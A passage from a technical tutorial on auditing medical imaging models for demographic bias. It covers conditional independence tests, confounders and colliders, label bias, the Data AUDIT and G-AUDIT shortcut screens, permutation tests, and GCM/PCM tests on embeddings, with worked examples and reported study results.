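If the best possible model also receives *A* as an input, equal meaning holds in every row, but equalised odds is not guaranteed in any of them. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the image reveals the group almost perfectly, the best image-only model behaves as if it knew the group. Chest X-rays can reveal race almost that well. In the earlier calculation, where "no finding" was three times as common in one group, a model of this kind gave very different scores to equal evidence. So where prevalence differs, a violation of equalised odds is weak evidence that the model is defective. *AI Alignment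 in Medical Imaging* (2025) similarly argues that either parity or equal sensitivity could flag an accurate, well-calibrated model as biased, and proposes using counterfactual images of the same patient instead.

Equal meaning has the opposite weakness, because a poor model can satisfy it. Suppose a disease affects 10% of both groups, and a model ranks patients in group 1 well but extracts no useful information from the images of group 2, so it gives everyone in group 2 a score of 0.10. If patients in group 1 who score 0.10 also have a 10% risk, then $Y \perp A \mid S$ holds, although the model is useless for group 2. An audit of a diagnostic model should therefore test both equal meaning and error rates among comparable patients, and report the error rates as well as the p-values.

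### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The choice of *C* determines which patients count as comparable. Holding the label fixed is often not enough because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, one label can cover very different forms of a disease. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones in every group. If 80% of the ill patients in group 1 and 40% of those in group 2 have severe disease, the model's sensitivity is 90% in group 1 and 80% in group 2. A test of $S \perp A \mid Y, C$ with severity in *C* would find no difference, because the model detects equally severe disease at the same rate in both groups.

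More variables do not always make a fairer comparison. Whether a variable belongs in *C* depends on its place in the causal diagram.

**A confounder** creates a false difference, and adjusting for it removes that difference. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a skin image dataset from two clinics. One mostly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, the other was a general practice, and they used different cameras. Suppose the high-risk clinic is in a town with an older population, and its camera makes any mole look slightly more suspicious to the model. Older patients will then get higher scores than younger patients with identical moles. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the difference.

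Adjusting for **a mediator**, a variable through which a demographic attribute affects the model's errors, can hide a real disparity. Models that outline breast tumours on MRI often do worse for younger women. According to Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, researchers commonly blame younger women's denser breasts. As an invented example for tumour detection, suppose a model misses 30% of tumours in dense breasts and 10% in others, and that 80% of younger and 30% of older women with tumours have dense breasts. It then misses 26% of tumours in younger women and 16% in older women. An audit that conditioned on density would find no age gap, even though the model misses 10 more tumours per 100 in younger women. Raghavan, Singh and Madabhushi (2026), in *Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion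 and Flow Models*, give the same warning about adjusting for mediators. The adjusted result is still useful because developers can see from it that they need to work on dense breasts, but it should appear next to the unadjusted one.

**A collider** is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it can create a difference between groups where there was none. Suppose 20% of chest X-rays show a nodule in both younger and older patients. A model flags 90% of X-rays with a nodule and 10% of those without, which comes to 26% of each age group. Doctors send everyone with a nodule for a follow-up CT scan. They also send half of the older patients without one, because cancer is more common at that age. Here are the results for 1,000 patients of each age group:

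| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all patients | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |
| Flagged, patients with a CT scan | 180 of 200 (90%) | 220 of 600 (37%) |

An auditor might well restrict the data to patients with a CT scan, because CT gives a more reliable diagnosis. This would produce a very large dependence on age unrelated to the model. Conditioning on the nodule as well would remove that dependence in this example, but in practice doctors also respond to subtler signs that the labels don't record.

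Sometimes the restriction happened before the auditor got the data, when somebody decided which patients to image. Pfohl and colleagues show that conditional tests may then be invalid for the wider population unless the auditor knows what determined inclusion. If inclusion depended only on the image or only on the group, the best possible model that uses group as an input still satisfies equal meaning in the wider population. If it depended only on the disease, the model's risk estimates will be wrong in the wider population, but equally wrong in every group. If it depended on both disease and group, as in the earlier example of a skin clinic that healthy patients from one group rarely reached, equal meaning in the dataset does not guarantee equal meaning outside it.

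A variable can have more than one role. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) gives the example of doctors who suspect interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue) and may order a scanning protocol designed to confirm it. The protocol changes the image, which is a reason to hold the protocol fixed. But the protocol also results from the doctor's suspicion, which may depend on both the disease and the patient's age or sex. If it does, the protocol is also a collider. No test on the images can determine which role matters more. The auditor can draw the diagram with someone who knows the hospital, fix *C* before looking at any results, and run the test with and without each disputed variable.

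### When the label is biased

Three of the five hypotheses involve *Y*, so the label errors that Bernhardt and colleagues warned about can mislead a test in either direction. Take the classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in both groups. Suppose doctors missed the disease in 90 of the 300 ill patients in group 1 and recorded them as healthy. The classifier flags 81 of those 90, and the audit counts all 81 as false positives:

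$$\text{Measured FPR in group 1} = \frac{70 + 81}{700 + 90} = 19\%$$

Group 2 stays at 10%, so a test of equalised odds would tend to reject the hypothesis even though the true error rates are equal. Adding more patients would only lower the p-value.

Now suppose the classifier has learned to miss the same patients as the doctors did. It flags only 9 of the 90, the same rate as for healthy people, so the measured false positive rate in group 1 is 10%. The measured sensitivity is 90%, and the classifier appears to satisfy equalised odds exactly. But it detects only 198 of the 300 ill patients in group 1, or 66%, against 90% in group 2. Adding hospital or scanner to *C* would not reveal this, because neither variable records which patients the doctors missed.

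An accurately recorded label can also be the wrong measure of what matters. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that used health costs as a proxy for health needs and therefore underestimated the needs of Black patients. A test that held cost fixed would have compared Black patients with White patients who had smaller needs.

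Parikh and colleagues measured how biased labels affect an audit, using a dataset of 1,506 breast MRI cases, each with two tumour outlines, one by an expert and one by an automatic tool. The automatic outlines were worse for younger women. They trained a model on expert outlines, with 349 women in each of three age groups, and scored it against both sets of outlines using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines and is 1 when they match exactly.

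| Model trained on | Scored against | Gap in Dice score between best and worst age group |
|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines | Expert outlines | 0.040 |
| Expert outlines | Automatic outlines | 0.056 |
| Automatic outlines | Expert outlines | 0.066 |

Scoring the same model against the biased outlines made the gap look 40% larger than it was. Training on them made the real gap 66% larger. The paper did not report results for training and test labels that share the same bias, which is the combination most like an ordinary audit and the one where the copying problem would arise.

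The team also tested whether the gap arose because younger women had more hard cases. They gave every age group the same mix of 143 easy and 206 hard cases, and the gap hardly changed, at 0.036. This suggests that hard cases in younger women are hard in a different way, although the definition of "hard" depended partly on how well the automatic tool had done. In another experiment, they replaced only the best expert outlines with automatic ones, for one age group at a time. The paper reports no meaningful effect, which is generous given that the gap reached 0.057 when the replacements were in the older group.

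### Screening a dataset with Data AUDIT and G-AUDIT

An auditor can only condition on variables that somebody thought to consider. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) propose searching for candidates before training a diagnostic model. They screen every recorded property of a dataset, such as the camera, the clinic or the presence of a ruler, for its potential as a shortcut. A property is dangerous if it helps predict the label and a network can recover it from the image.

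The first measure, *utility*, is the mutual information between the property *V* and the label:

$$MI(V;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid V)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so utility is the reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis once you know *V*. To find the second measure, *detectability*, the researchers train a network to predict *V* from the images. They do this in three rounds, each time holding out a different third of the data, so that every image gets a prediction $\hat{V}$ from a network that never saw it. Detectability is the information that the prediction shares with the true value once the label is known:

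$$CMI(\hat{V};V \mid Y) = H(\hat{V} \mid Y) - H(\hat{V} \mid V, Y)$$

A permutation test then checks whether this result could be due to chance. It shuffles the values of *V* among similar cases, which breaks any link with $\hat{V}$ beyond what the label explains, and compares the observed result with the results of 1,000 such shuffles.

An experiment with an invisible artifact shows why the method conditions on the label. The team used 7,387 images from HAM10000, a skin image dataset, after removing repeats. They invented a property that left no trace in the images and assigned it at random, but with a higher probability for malignant cases. Networks trained to detect the property still did much better than chance, because they detected malignancy, which was correlated with it. Given the label, the shared information was indistinguishable from zero, which is correct for a property that the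 images don't show.

The test remained almost as sensitive to real artifacts after conditioning. When the researchers added random noise to images, the test detected it down to a standard deviation of 0.01, where a network's AUROC for detecting the noise was only 0.71. At 0.001, the AUROC was 0.53 and the test found nothing. In a larger trial, the researchers combined several artifacts with different strengths of association, and the test detected 32 of the 36 combinations. The four it missed all involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models.

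The two measures also predicted how much an artifact would hurt model performance. The team heavily compressed 1,000 images, choosing malignant ones more often, and then tested diagnostic models on images where only the benign ones were compressed. As the artifact's utility in the training data rose, the models' AUROC quickly fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Among artifacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones reduced performance more.

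Among HAM10000's real properties, the image's source was the biggest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink markings. The researchers left age, sex and lesion position out of the ranking because these are clinically relevant to skin cancer. That exclusion is a judgement about the causal diagram and cannot be derived from the two measures.

The successor, G-AUDIT, extends the method to text and tables. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe it, and ICT&health reported in July 2026 that the work, a collaboration with the US Food and Drug Administration, had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. To condition on the label, G-AUDIT trains a separate network within each value of *Y*, so that no network can use the diagnosis as a clue. On the 25,331 training images of another skin dataset, ISIC 2019, leaving out those with missing records,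 the results were:

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest properties are unrelated to the patient. Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or clinic, and networks could recover the original size even after the researchers resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. To estimate how much such properties could hurt performance, the researchers added an obvious artificial mark with the same utility, then reversed its link with the diagnosis at test time. AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real properties are harder to detect than the mark and their links with the diagnosis rarely reverse completely.

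Skin colour scored zero for utility, but a diagnostic model may still work less well on dark skin. Both tools test one property at a time for shortcuts to the label, so they would not detect a group whose lesions are harder to see.

G-AUDIT does not condition on the label when the input causes the label, because the label may then be a collider. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of deaths in intensive care. If injuries and disease can each cause death, a patient who died without injuries is more likely to have had a disease, even if the two are unrelated among all patients. The causal direction is harder to decide for chest X-rays, because the disease shapes the image but most labels come from reports that radiologists wrote after looking at it. The radiologists may also have known the patient's age, sex or race. Drenkow and colleagues faced an unclear direction in a set of 5,201 passages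 from medical records, so they calculated detectability with and without conditioning on the label and found only small differences.

Those records also show a practical limit on the choice of *C*. The task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients, and in two of its three versions the clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex, so it is an obvious variable to hold fixed. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, so men and women can't be compared within that specialty. About 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, which leaves very few patients of any other race to compare them with.

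## Testing the model's scores and decisions within comparable groups

When there are only a few conditioning variables, such as hospital and radiograph view, and each takes only a few values, an auditor can test conditional independence without a statistical model. The auditor sorts patients with the same values into strata, compares the groups within each stratum and averages the results.

### A stratified test, step by step

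Suppose the hypothesis is that two groups of patients have equal false positive rates within each hospital. The auditor keeps only the radiographs without the finding, which fixes the label, and splits them by hospital. These counts are invented, with one radiograph per patient:

| | Group 1: flagged / total | Group 2: flagged / total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital P | 240 / 2,000 (12%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) | 2 points |
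| Hospital Q | 80 / 400 (20%) | 60 / 600 (10%) | 10 points |

The next step is to average the gaps:

$$\bar\Delta = \sum_l w_l \Delta_l$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is the gap in stratum *l*, and the weights $w_l$ add up to 1. Equal weights give an average gap of 6 points, and weighting each hospital by its number of patients gives 4. The first figure describes the average hospital and the second describes the average patient, so the auditor should choose the weights before seeing the gaps and report the choice. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the average, which is a good reason to publish the gap for every stratum.

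To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the group labels among the patients of each hospital, recalculates the average gap, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. If the flag is independent of the group within each hospital, the real labelling is as likely as any shuffled one, so the real gap should be typical of the shuffled gaps. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. It is valid if patients in the same stratum (here, the same hospital) are interchangeable under the null hypothesis.

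A permutation test can reject fairness too often if it shuffles people without holding the label fixed. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated two groups of 200 people, with a prevalence of 80% in one and 20% in the other. The classifier missed 10% of positive cases in both groups, so it was fair by this measure. A test that shuffled everyone together still rejected fairness 12% of the time at the 0.05 level. One group has about 160 positive cases and the other about 40, but shuffling gives each about 100. The gap between the groups' miss rates therefore varies less in the shuffled data, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points instead of 5.3.

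Shuffling positive cases only among positive cases avoids the problem. DiCiccio and colleagues also recommend studentising the gap, which means dividing it by its estimated standard error, in the real data and in every shuffle. This brought the rejection rate to 4.9%.

Studentising matters even more for AUROC, because shuffling tests whether the groups have the same distribution of scores, and two groups can have different distributions but equal AUROCs. Resampling patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, also tests the AUROCs alone, but it needs reasonably large groups. In the simulation with 40 positive cases in one group, a basic version of resampling rejected fairness 11% of the time.

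### Repeated images, many groups and small strata

The MIMIC-CXR test set of Lotfinia and colleagues has 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, or about four each. If a model always made the same decision for all four of a patient's images, 400 images would carry only as much information as 100 patients, and the gap expected by chance would be twice as large as if every image were independent. The measured ratio between these two gaps was 2.1 for false positive rates, 1.4 for sensitivity and 1.2 for AUROC.

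Treating images as independent led to false alarms in half of the tests of false positive rates, 21% of tests of sensitivity and 13% of tests of AUROC. Shuffling or resampling whole patients fixes this. Unlike resampling, shuffling gets awkward when view is a conditioning variable, because a patient with images in two strata could be assigned a different race in each.

Not every published gap comes from this mistake. In Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' study, underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by 12.2 points between groups defined by both race and sex. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance would produce a gap of 1.7 points if the images were independent. Multiplying by their ratio for repeated images raises this to only about 3.6 points.

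Audits often report the gap between the best and worst groups, which grows with the number of groups even if the model treats them all alike. If each group has 400 healthy patients and a true false positive rate of 20%, the highest and lowest measured rates differ on average by 2.3 percentage points with two groups, 4.1 with four and 5.7 with eight. The auditor should therefore calculate the best-minus-worst gap in every shuffle or resample and compare the observed gap with those.

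Testing many models can also produce false alarms. Among 117 fair models, about six would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

Some strata contain too few patients from one group to compare. Lotfinia and colleagues included a group only if it had at least 20 labelled images in the stratum, with and without the finding. Even so, after they split patients by hospital, view and age, most resamples left some group with no images showing the finding or none without it. For race gaps in AUROC, a typical model had only 258 usable resamples out of 1,000. Merging strata helps, but it brings back some of the confounding that stratifying was meant to remove. An auditor who drops strata instead should say which patients the result no longer covers.

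### What 117 chest X-ray models showed

Lotfinia and colleagues left nine public image encoders unchanged and fitted a logistic regression classifier to each encoder's embeddings for each of 13 findings. They compared four race groups, the two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance. They measured the gap between the best and worst groups within each stratum, then averaged the gaps across strata with equal weights.

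The table shows how many of the 117 models had a significant gap between race groups.

| Comparison | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients pooled | 40 | 70 | 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0 | 0 | 107 |
| CheXpert only | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Average over hospitals | 0 | 6 or fewer | 114 |
| Average over hospital and view | 0 | 6 or fewer | 102 |
| Average over hospital and age | 0 | 6 or fewer | 103 |
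| Average over hospital, view and age | 0 | 6 or fewer | 88 |

The gaps in false positive rates were still significant in three quarters of the models when hospital, view and age band were all held fixed, so these three factors do not explain them. The cause could be severity of illness, exposure settings, errors in the labels or the model's response to race itself, but these tests cannot distinguish between them.

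Results for sex were similar. False positive rates differed significantly between the sexes in 93 models in MIMIC-CXR and 55 in CheXpert, but in none of the 54 models tested on NIH ChestX-ray14. AUROC differed significantly in only one of five datasets, the Spanish collection PadChest, mostly for cardiomegaly. By contrast, AUROC differed significantly between age bands within hospitals in 64 models, so many models are worse at recognising disease in some age groups than in others.

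The gap in false positive rates between insurance groups mostly disappears after conditioning on age. Within hospitals, these rates differed significantly by insurance in 116 models. But patients aged 60 or over account for 81% of the radiographs under Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and for about 30% under Medicaid and private insurance. When age band was also held fixed, only 18 models had a significant gap. Part of that drop comes from lower statistical power, since the median gap only shrank from 8.9 percentage points to 6.3. But chance alone would now produce a gap of 5.4 points, up from 2.0, so it could account for most of the remaining gap.

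The team then repeated the race tests on 299 further models. Some used encoders the team had trained on race-balanced data, or on radiology reports with demographic terms removed. Others used an untrained encoder with random weights. None of the changes helped much. Within hospitals, the median gap in false positive rates was 9.6 points with race-balanced encoders, 9.3 with the random encoder and 9.2 with the public ones. Since the untrained encoder gave about the same gap, the encoder's training is probably not the main cause. The images, the labels and the final classifier are more likely causes.

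Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that race groups within a hospital differ at the decision threshold but not in how well the models rank their images. The evidence for a threshold difference is strong, but the evidence for equal ranking is weaker because the AUROC tests had much less power. Most radiographs lack any given finding, so false positive rates are estimated from many images, while AUROC also depends on the few images that have the finding. The 117 models were also tested on the same patients, so their null AUROC results are far from independent.

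### Equal ranking, unequal error rates

It may seem odd that a model can rank two groups equally well and still make different errors in them. It happens when all the scores in one group are somewhat lower. In this invented example, every score in group 2 is 0.10 below its counterpart in group 1:

| | Healthy patients' scores | Ill patients' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 |
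| Group 2 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a group. In each group, the ill patient scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the model flags two of five healthy patients and four of five ill ones in group 1. In group 2, it flags one of five healthy patients and three of five ill ones, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more disease. Lowering group 2's threshold to 0.40 would make both error rates the same as in group 1, without retraining.

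If score shifts like this explain the gaps, the group with the lowest false positive rate should also tend to have the lowest sensitivity. This was true of 60 of the 117 models in MIMIC-CXR, compared with about 29 expected if the two rates were unrelated. Among patients under 40, a typical model flagged 13% of images without the finding from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% from White patients. It detected 50% of findings in the Hispanic or Latino group and 70% in the White group. Comparing only false positive rates would have made the model appear to favour the Hispanic or Latino patients.

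The pattern was much weaker in CheXpert, where 48 models showed it, compared with 39 expected by chance. No individual race gap in sensitivity was significant within either hospital.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model, but they did not test separate thresholds. A shift in scores can be legitimate if, as in the underdiagnosis dispute, it reflects a real difference in prevalence. Separate thresholds would then equalise the error rates, but patients with the same estimated risk could get different decisions depending on their group.

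### Continuous confounders and the conditional permutation test

Stratifying by exact value does not work for variables such as age in years or radiation dose, which take too many values. Auditors usually divide these variables into bands, but a test within bands can reject a true hypothesis. Suppose that in the band from 60 to 79, the average age is 74 in group 1 and 66 in group 2, and the model gives older patients higher scores regardless of group. The score is then independent of group given exact age, but not given the band. A larger sample would make a false rejection more likely.

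Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, avoid bands by shuffling unevenly. In an audit, this means shuffling the group labels among all patients, with a preference for arrangements that are plausible given each patient's age. Let $q(a \mid c)$ be the probability that a patient with confounder value *c* belongs to group *a*. The probability of choosing the arrangement π is

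$$P(\pi) = \frac{\prod_i q(A_{\pi(i)} \mid C_i)}{\sum_{\pi'} \prod_i q(A_{\pi'(i)} \mid C_i)}$$

The numerator is the product of each patient's probability, given their age, of belonging to the group that the arrangement assigns them. The denominator is the sum of this product over all possible arrangements, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

There are far too many arrangements to calculate that sum, but choosing between two of them only takes a ratio. Suppose 80% of 75-year-olds and 30% of 45-year-olds belong to group 1. A 75-year-old from group 1 and a 45-year-old from group 2 might swap labels. The odds of swapping against staying are

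$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.7} = 0.11$$

So this pair swaps about 10% of the time, while two patients of the same age swap half the time. Shuffling this way preserves the relationship between age and group but removes any link between group and score that age doesn't explain.

The full procedure is:

1. Estimate *q*, ideally from separate records.
2. Pair up the patients at random and let each pair swap or stay according to its odds. Repeat with new pairs, for example 50 times. This gives a starting arrangement.
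3. From the starting arrangement, produce *M* shuffled datasets, each with its own 50 rounds of swaps.
4. Calculate the test statistic, such as the correlation between group and score, in the real data and in each shuffled dataset.

The detour through a starting arrangement puts the real data and all the shuffled datasets the same number of rounds away from it. Under the null hypothesis, nothing then distinguishes the real dataset from the others. The p-value is

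$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled datasets with a statistic at least as large as the real one}}{1 + M}$$

If 4 of 999 shuffled datasets give a value at least as large as the real one, *p* = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The 1 added to each count is for the real arrangement, so the p-value can never be zero.

The test's reliability depends on how accurate *q* is. Shah and Peters proved that without some assumption about the data, no test of conditional independence with continuous variables can both control Type I error and have useful power. Berrett and colleagues proved that an error in *q* raises the Type I error rate by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions of the whole sample, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. If *q* has the right form and *k* unknown parameters, and the auditor estimates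 it from *N* separate records to test *n* patients, this distance is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{nk/N}$.

Auditors can estimate the link between age and group from separate records without images, and a hospital usually has the ages of far more patients than it has labelled X-rays. If the label is one of the conditioning variables, the separate records need labels too. In simulations with 50 observations and 20 confounders, the Type I error rate was already very close to 5% once there were more than 50 separate records. It rose when the researchers assumed a straight-line relationship but the true one was curved.

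### Spisak's partial and full confounder tests

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) adapts the conditional permutation test to models that have already been trained. The software, mlconfound, needs only the labels, the model's predictions and the values of the suspected confounder. It offers two tests, and a small p-value indicates a problem in one but is reassuring in the other.

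| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a small p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | $S \perp C \mid Y$: the prediction is related to the confounder only through the label | The model is biased by the confounder |
| Full confounder test | $S \perp Y \mid C$: the prediction is related to the label only through the confounder | The confounder does not fully explain the model's success |

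When the confounder is a demographic attribute, the partial test becomes a test of equalised odds for scores. The full test checks whether the model has learned anything about the disease beyond what can be predicted from that attribute, such as the patient's age. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features*, a January 2026 study of UK Biobank brain scans, applies both tests and interprets the p-values in this way.

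The partial test shuffles the confounder among patients, so the software has to estimate how the confounder depends on the label. It fits a smooth curve with normally distributed scatter if the confounder is a number, and uses multinomial logistic regression if it is a category. The test makes no assumption about the distribution of the model's predictions, which is sensible because machine learning predictions often have oddly shaped distributions.

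In Spisak's simulations, the partial test kept Type I error near 5% for curved relationships and for all but the most extreme departures from a normal distribution. Partial Spearman correlation, a common rank-based shortcut, rejected true null hypotheses too often even when the departures were slight. The conditional permutation test also rejected them too often when it used a straight line to model a curved relationship.

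The preprint, *Statistical Quantification of Confounding Bias in Predictive Modelling* (2021), gives the power for individual settings. These ranges cover different strengths of the links between label, confounder and prediction:

| Sample size | Power if the confounder explains about 4% of the variance in predictions | Power if it explains about 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7–44% | 38–84% |
| 100 | 17–54% | 75–98% |
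| 500 | 84–100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 94–100% | 100% |

Spisak then tested models that make predictions from functional brain connectivity, a measure of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. One predicted fluid intelligence in 999 people from the Human Connectome Project. The other predicted autism diagnoses in 866 people from ABIDE, a collection of scans from many centres. Each model came in three versions: uncorrected, with the confounder regressed out of the input features, and with the features adjusted by COMBAT, a standard method for removing differences between batches or scanners. The p-values of the partial test were:

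| Model and confounder | Uncorrected | Regression | COMBAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, stage of data collection | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence, age group | < 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Autism, imaging centre | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Autism, head motion | < 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The uncorrected models were biased in all four cases, including by the stage of data collection, which few researchers would think to check. COMBAT, which is designed to remove the effects of imaging centre, did not remove them fully. A p-value of 1.0 means that almost every shuffled confounder was at least as closely related to the predictions as the real one, so the regression probably removed more than the bias.

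Only the preprint reports the full test on these models. The p-value was below 0.0001 for every uncorrected and every COMBAT-corrected model, so none of them relied on the confounder alone. The preprint also described an autism model that seemed to rely almost entirely on head motion, even after regression was meant to remove it. The published version reports different results for regression and no longer shows this effect, so auditors should not cite the preprint's finding as a warning against regression.

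An auditor using these tests on a medical imaging model would usually have to condition on more than the label. A logistic regression that predicts the patient's group from the label, age, hospital and view can supply *q* for the conditional permutation test. The test also assumes independent observations, so the auditor should keep one image per patient or average each patient's scores. It is valid with any test statistic chosen in advance, but its power depends on that choice. For instance, the correlation between score and age can be close to zero when the model gives both the youngest and the oldest patients high scores. The auditor can notice such a pattern by plotting a single score against age, but this is much harder with an embedding of hundreds of numbers.

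## Testing image embeddings for demographic information

A probe can show that an embedding predicts a patient's race, but not where that information comes from. In data pooled from Boston and Stanford, the probe could predict race from traces of the scanner alone. An auditor can test $E \perp A \mid C$ to find out whether the embedding $E$ reveals anything about race $A$ beyond what ordinary measurements $C$, such as hospital, view and age, already reveal.

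An embedding is harder to test than a score because information about the attribute may lie in one of its numbers, in a combination of several, or in how widely they vary, and the auditor rarely knows which in advance. Four families of tests handle this in different ways. As with scores, each patient should contribute only one embedding.

### The generalised covariance measure

The generalised covariance measure (GCM) tests whether the part of the embedding that *C* cannot predict is correlated with the part of the attribute that *C* cannot predict. It comes from Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, the paper that also contains their impossibility theorem. For a single embedding number $E_j$, with sex coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, the steps are:

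1. Predict *A* from *C* with any regression method and subtract the prediction from the true value. If 45% of patients with a given hospital, view and age are women, the residual is 0.55 for a woman and −0.45 for a man.
2. Predict $E_j$ from *C* and take the residual in the same way.
3. Multiply each patient's two residuals to get a product $R_i$.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error:

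$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{R}}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

If $E_j$ is independent of *A* given *C*, the products average zero in the long run. In large samples *T* then follows a standard normal distribution, provided the two regressions are accurate enough.

Suppose 10,000 patients have an average product of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.03}{1} = 3$$

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.003. With 1,000 patients and the same average, *T* would be 0.95 and the p-value 0.34.

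GCM differs from partial correlation, an older test, in its denominator. Partial correlation divides by the product of the two residuals' standard deviations. The two denominators differ when both residuals vary more widely at some values of *C* than at others. In an example from Shah and Peters, both residuals scatter in proportion to a normally distributed confounder. The products of the residuals then have a variance of 3, but partial correlation in effect uses 1, so at the 0.05 level it would reject a true hypothesis about 26% of the time. Testing whether the residuals are fully independent would not help, because in this example both tend to be large for the same patients, which makes them dependent even though the hypothesis is true.

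To test a whole embedding, the auditor repeats the steps for every number in it and takes the largest $|T_j|$. The threshold for rejection must account for how many numbers are tested. If an embedding had 768 independent numbers and no information about sex, the largest $|T_j|$ would still exceed 3 in about 87% of audits, and the auditor would need a value of about 4 to reject at the 0.05 level. Real embedding numbers are correlated with each other, so Shah and Peters simulate normal variables with the same correlations as the residual products and compare the largest $|T_j|$ with the maximum of those variables.

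Kook and Lundborg (2024), in *Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data*, combine the numbers differently. With $\bar{R}$ now the list of *d* average products and Σ their covariance matrix, they calculate

$$T = n\,\bar{R}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bar{R}$$

and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. The maximum has good power when only a few numbers carry the information. A sum over all of them can pick up many weak signals, but it also adds up many small regression errors, and Shah and Peters warn that such a test may reject too often when the embedding is large.

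Kook and Lundborg consider GCM impractical for high-dimensional data because it needs a separate regression for every number in the embedding, but how long this takes depends on the regression method. With three or four measurements in *C*, 768 linear regressions take very little time, while 768 carefully tuned random forests might take a lot.

### A dependence that GCM misses

GCM can detect a dependence only if the residuals are correlated on average. Suppose that, among patients with the same hospital, view and age, an embedding number takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and that 60% of these patients are women:

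| Embedding number | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are women | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Average residual of sex | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average product in GCM | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The products average zero, so GCM has no power here, no matter how many patients there are. A linear probe on this number would also do no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). But the dependence could still matter, because if the model flags patients whose value is 1, it flags 44% of the women and 17% of the men.

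The auditor could rescue GCM by adding the square of every embedding number to the list, and Shah and Peters allow any transformation chosen without looking at the data. But there are endless transformations to choose from. The projected covariance measure (PCM), which Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, introduced, learns a suitable one from half of the patients and tests it on the other half:

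1. Split the patients at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, fit a model *g* that predicts *A* from both *E* and *C*, and a model *m* that predicts *A* from *C* alone.
3. In the same half, estimate *v*, the variance of *A* around the prediction of *g*, and define

$$f(E, C) = \frac{g(E, C) - m(C)}{v(E, C)}$$

4. In the second half, predict *A* from *C* and predict *f* from *C*, and keep both residuals.
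5. Multiply each patient's residuals and calculate *T* as in GCM, with *n* as the number of patients in the second half. Reject if *T* is large and positive.

The function *f* measures how much the embedding changes the prediction of the attribute, with more weight where the prediction is more certain. In the example, *g* − *m* is 0.2, −0.4 and 0.2 for the three values. The variance is 0.16 for all three, so dividing by it does not affect *T*. The product of the residual of sex and *g* − *m* averages 0.04, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three values, and 0.08 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.126. If the model has learned *f* correctly, 100 patients in the second half give a *T* of about 6.3.

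The split is necessary because a flexible model can find a pattern linking sex to almost any set of 768 numbers. If the auditor tested the pattern on the same patients used to find it, PCM would reject true null hypotheses very often. The p-value also depends on which random split is used, so Kook and Lundborg average *T* over 5 to 10 splits. They still compare the average with a standard normal distribution, which makes the test conservative.

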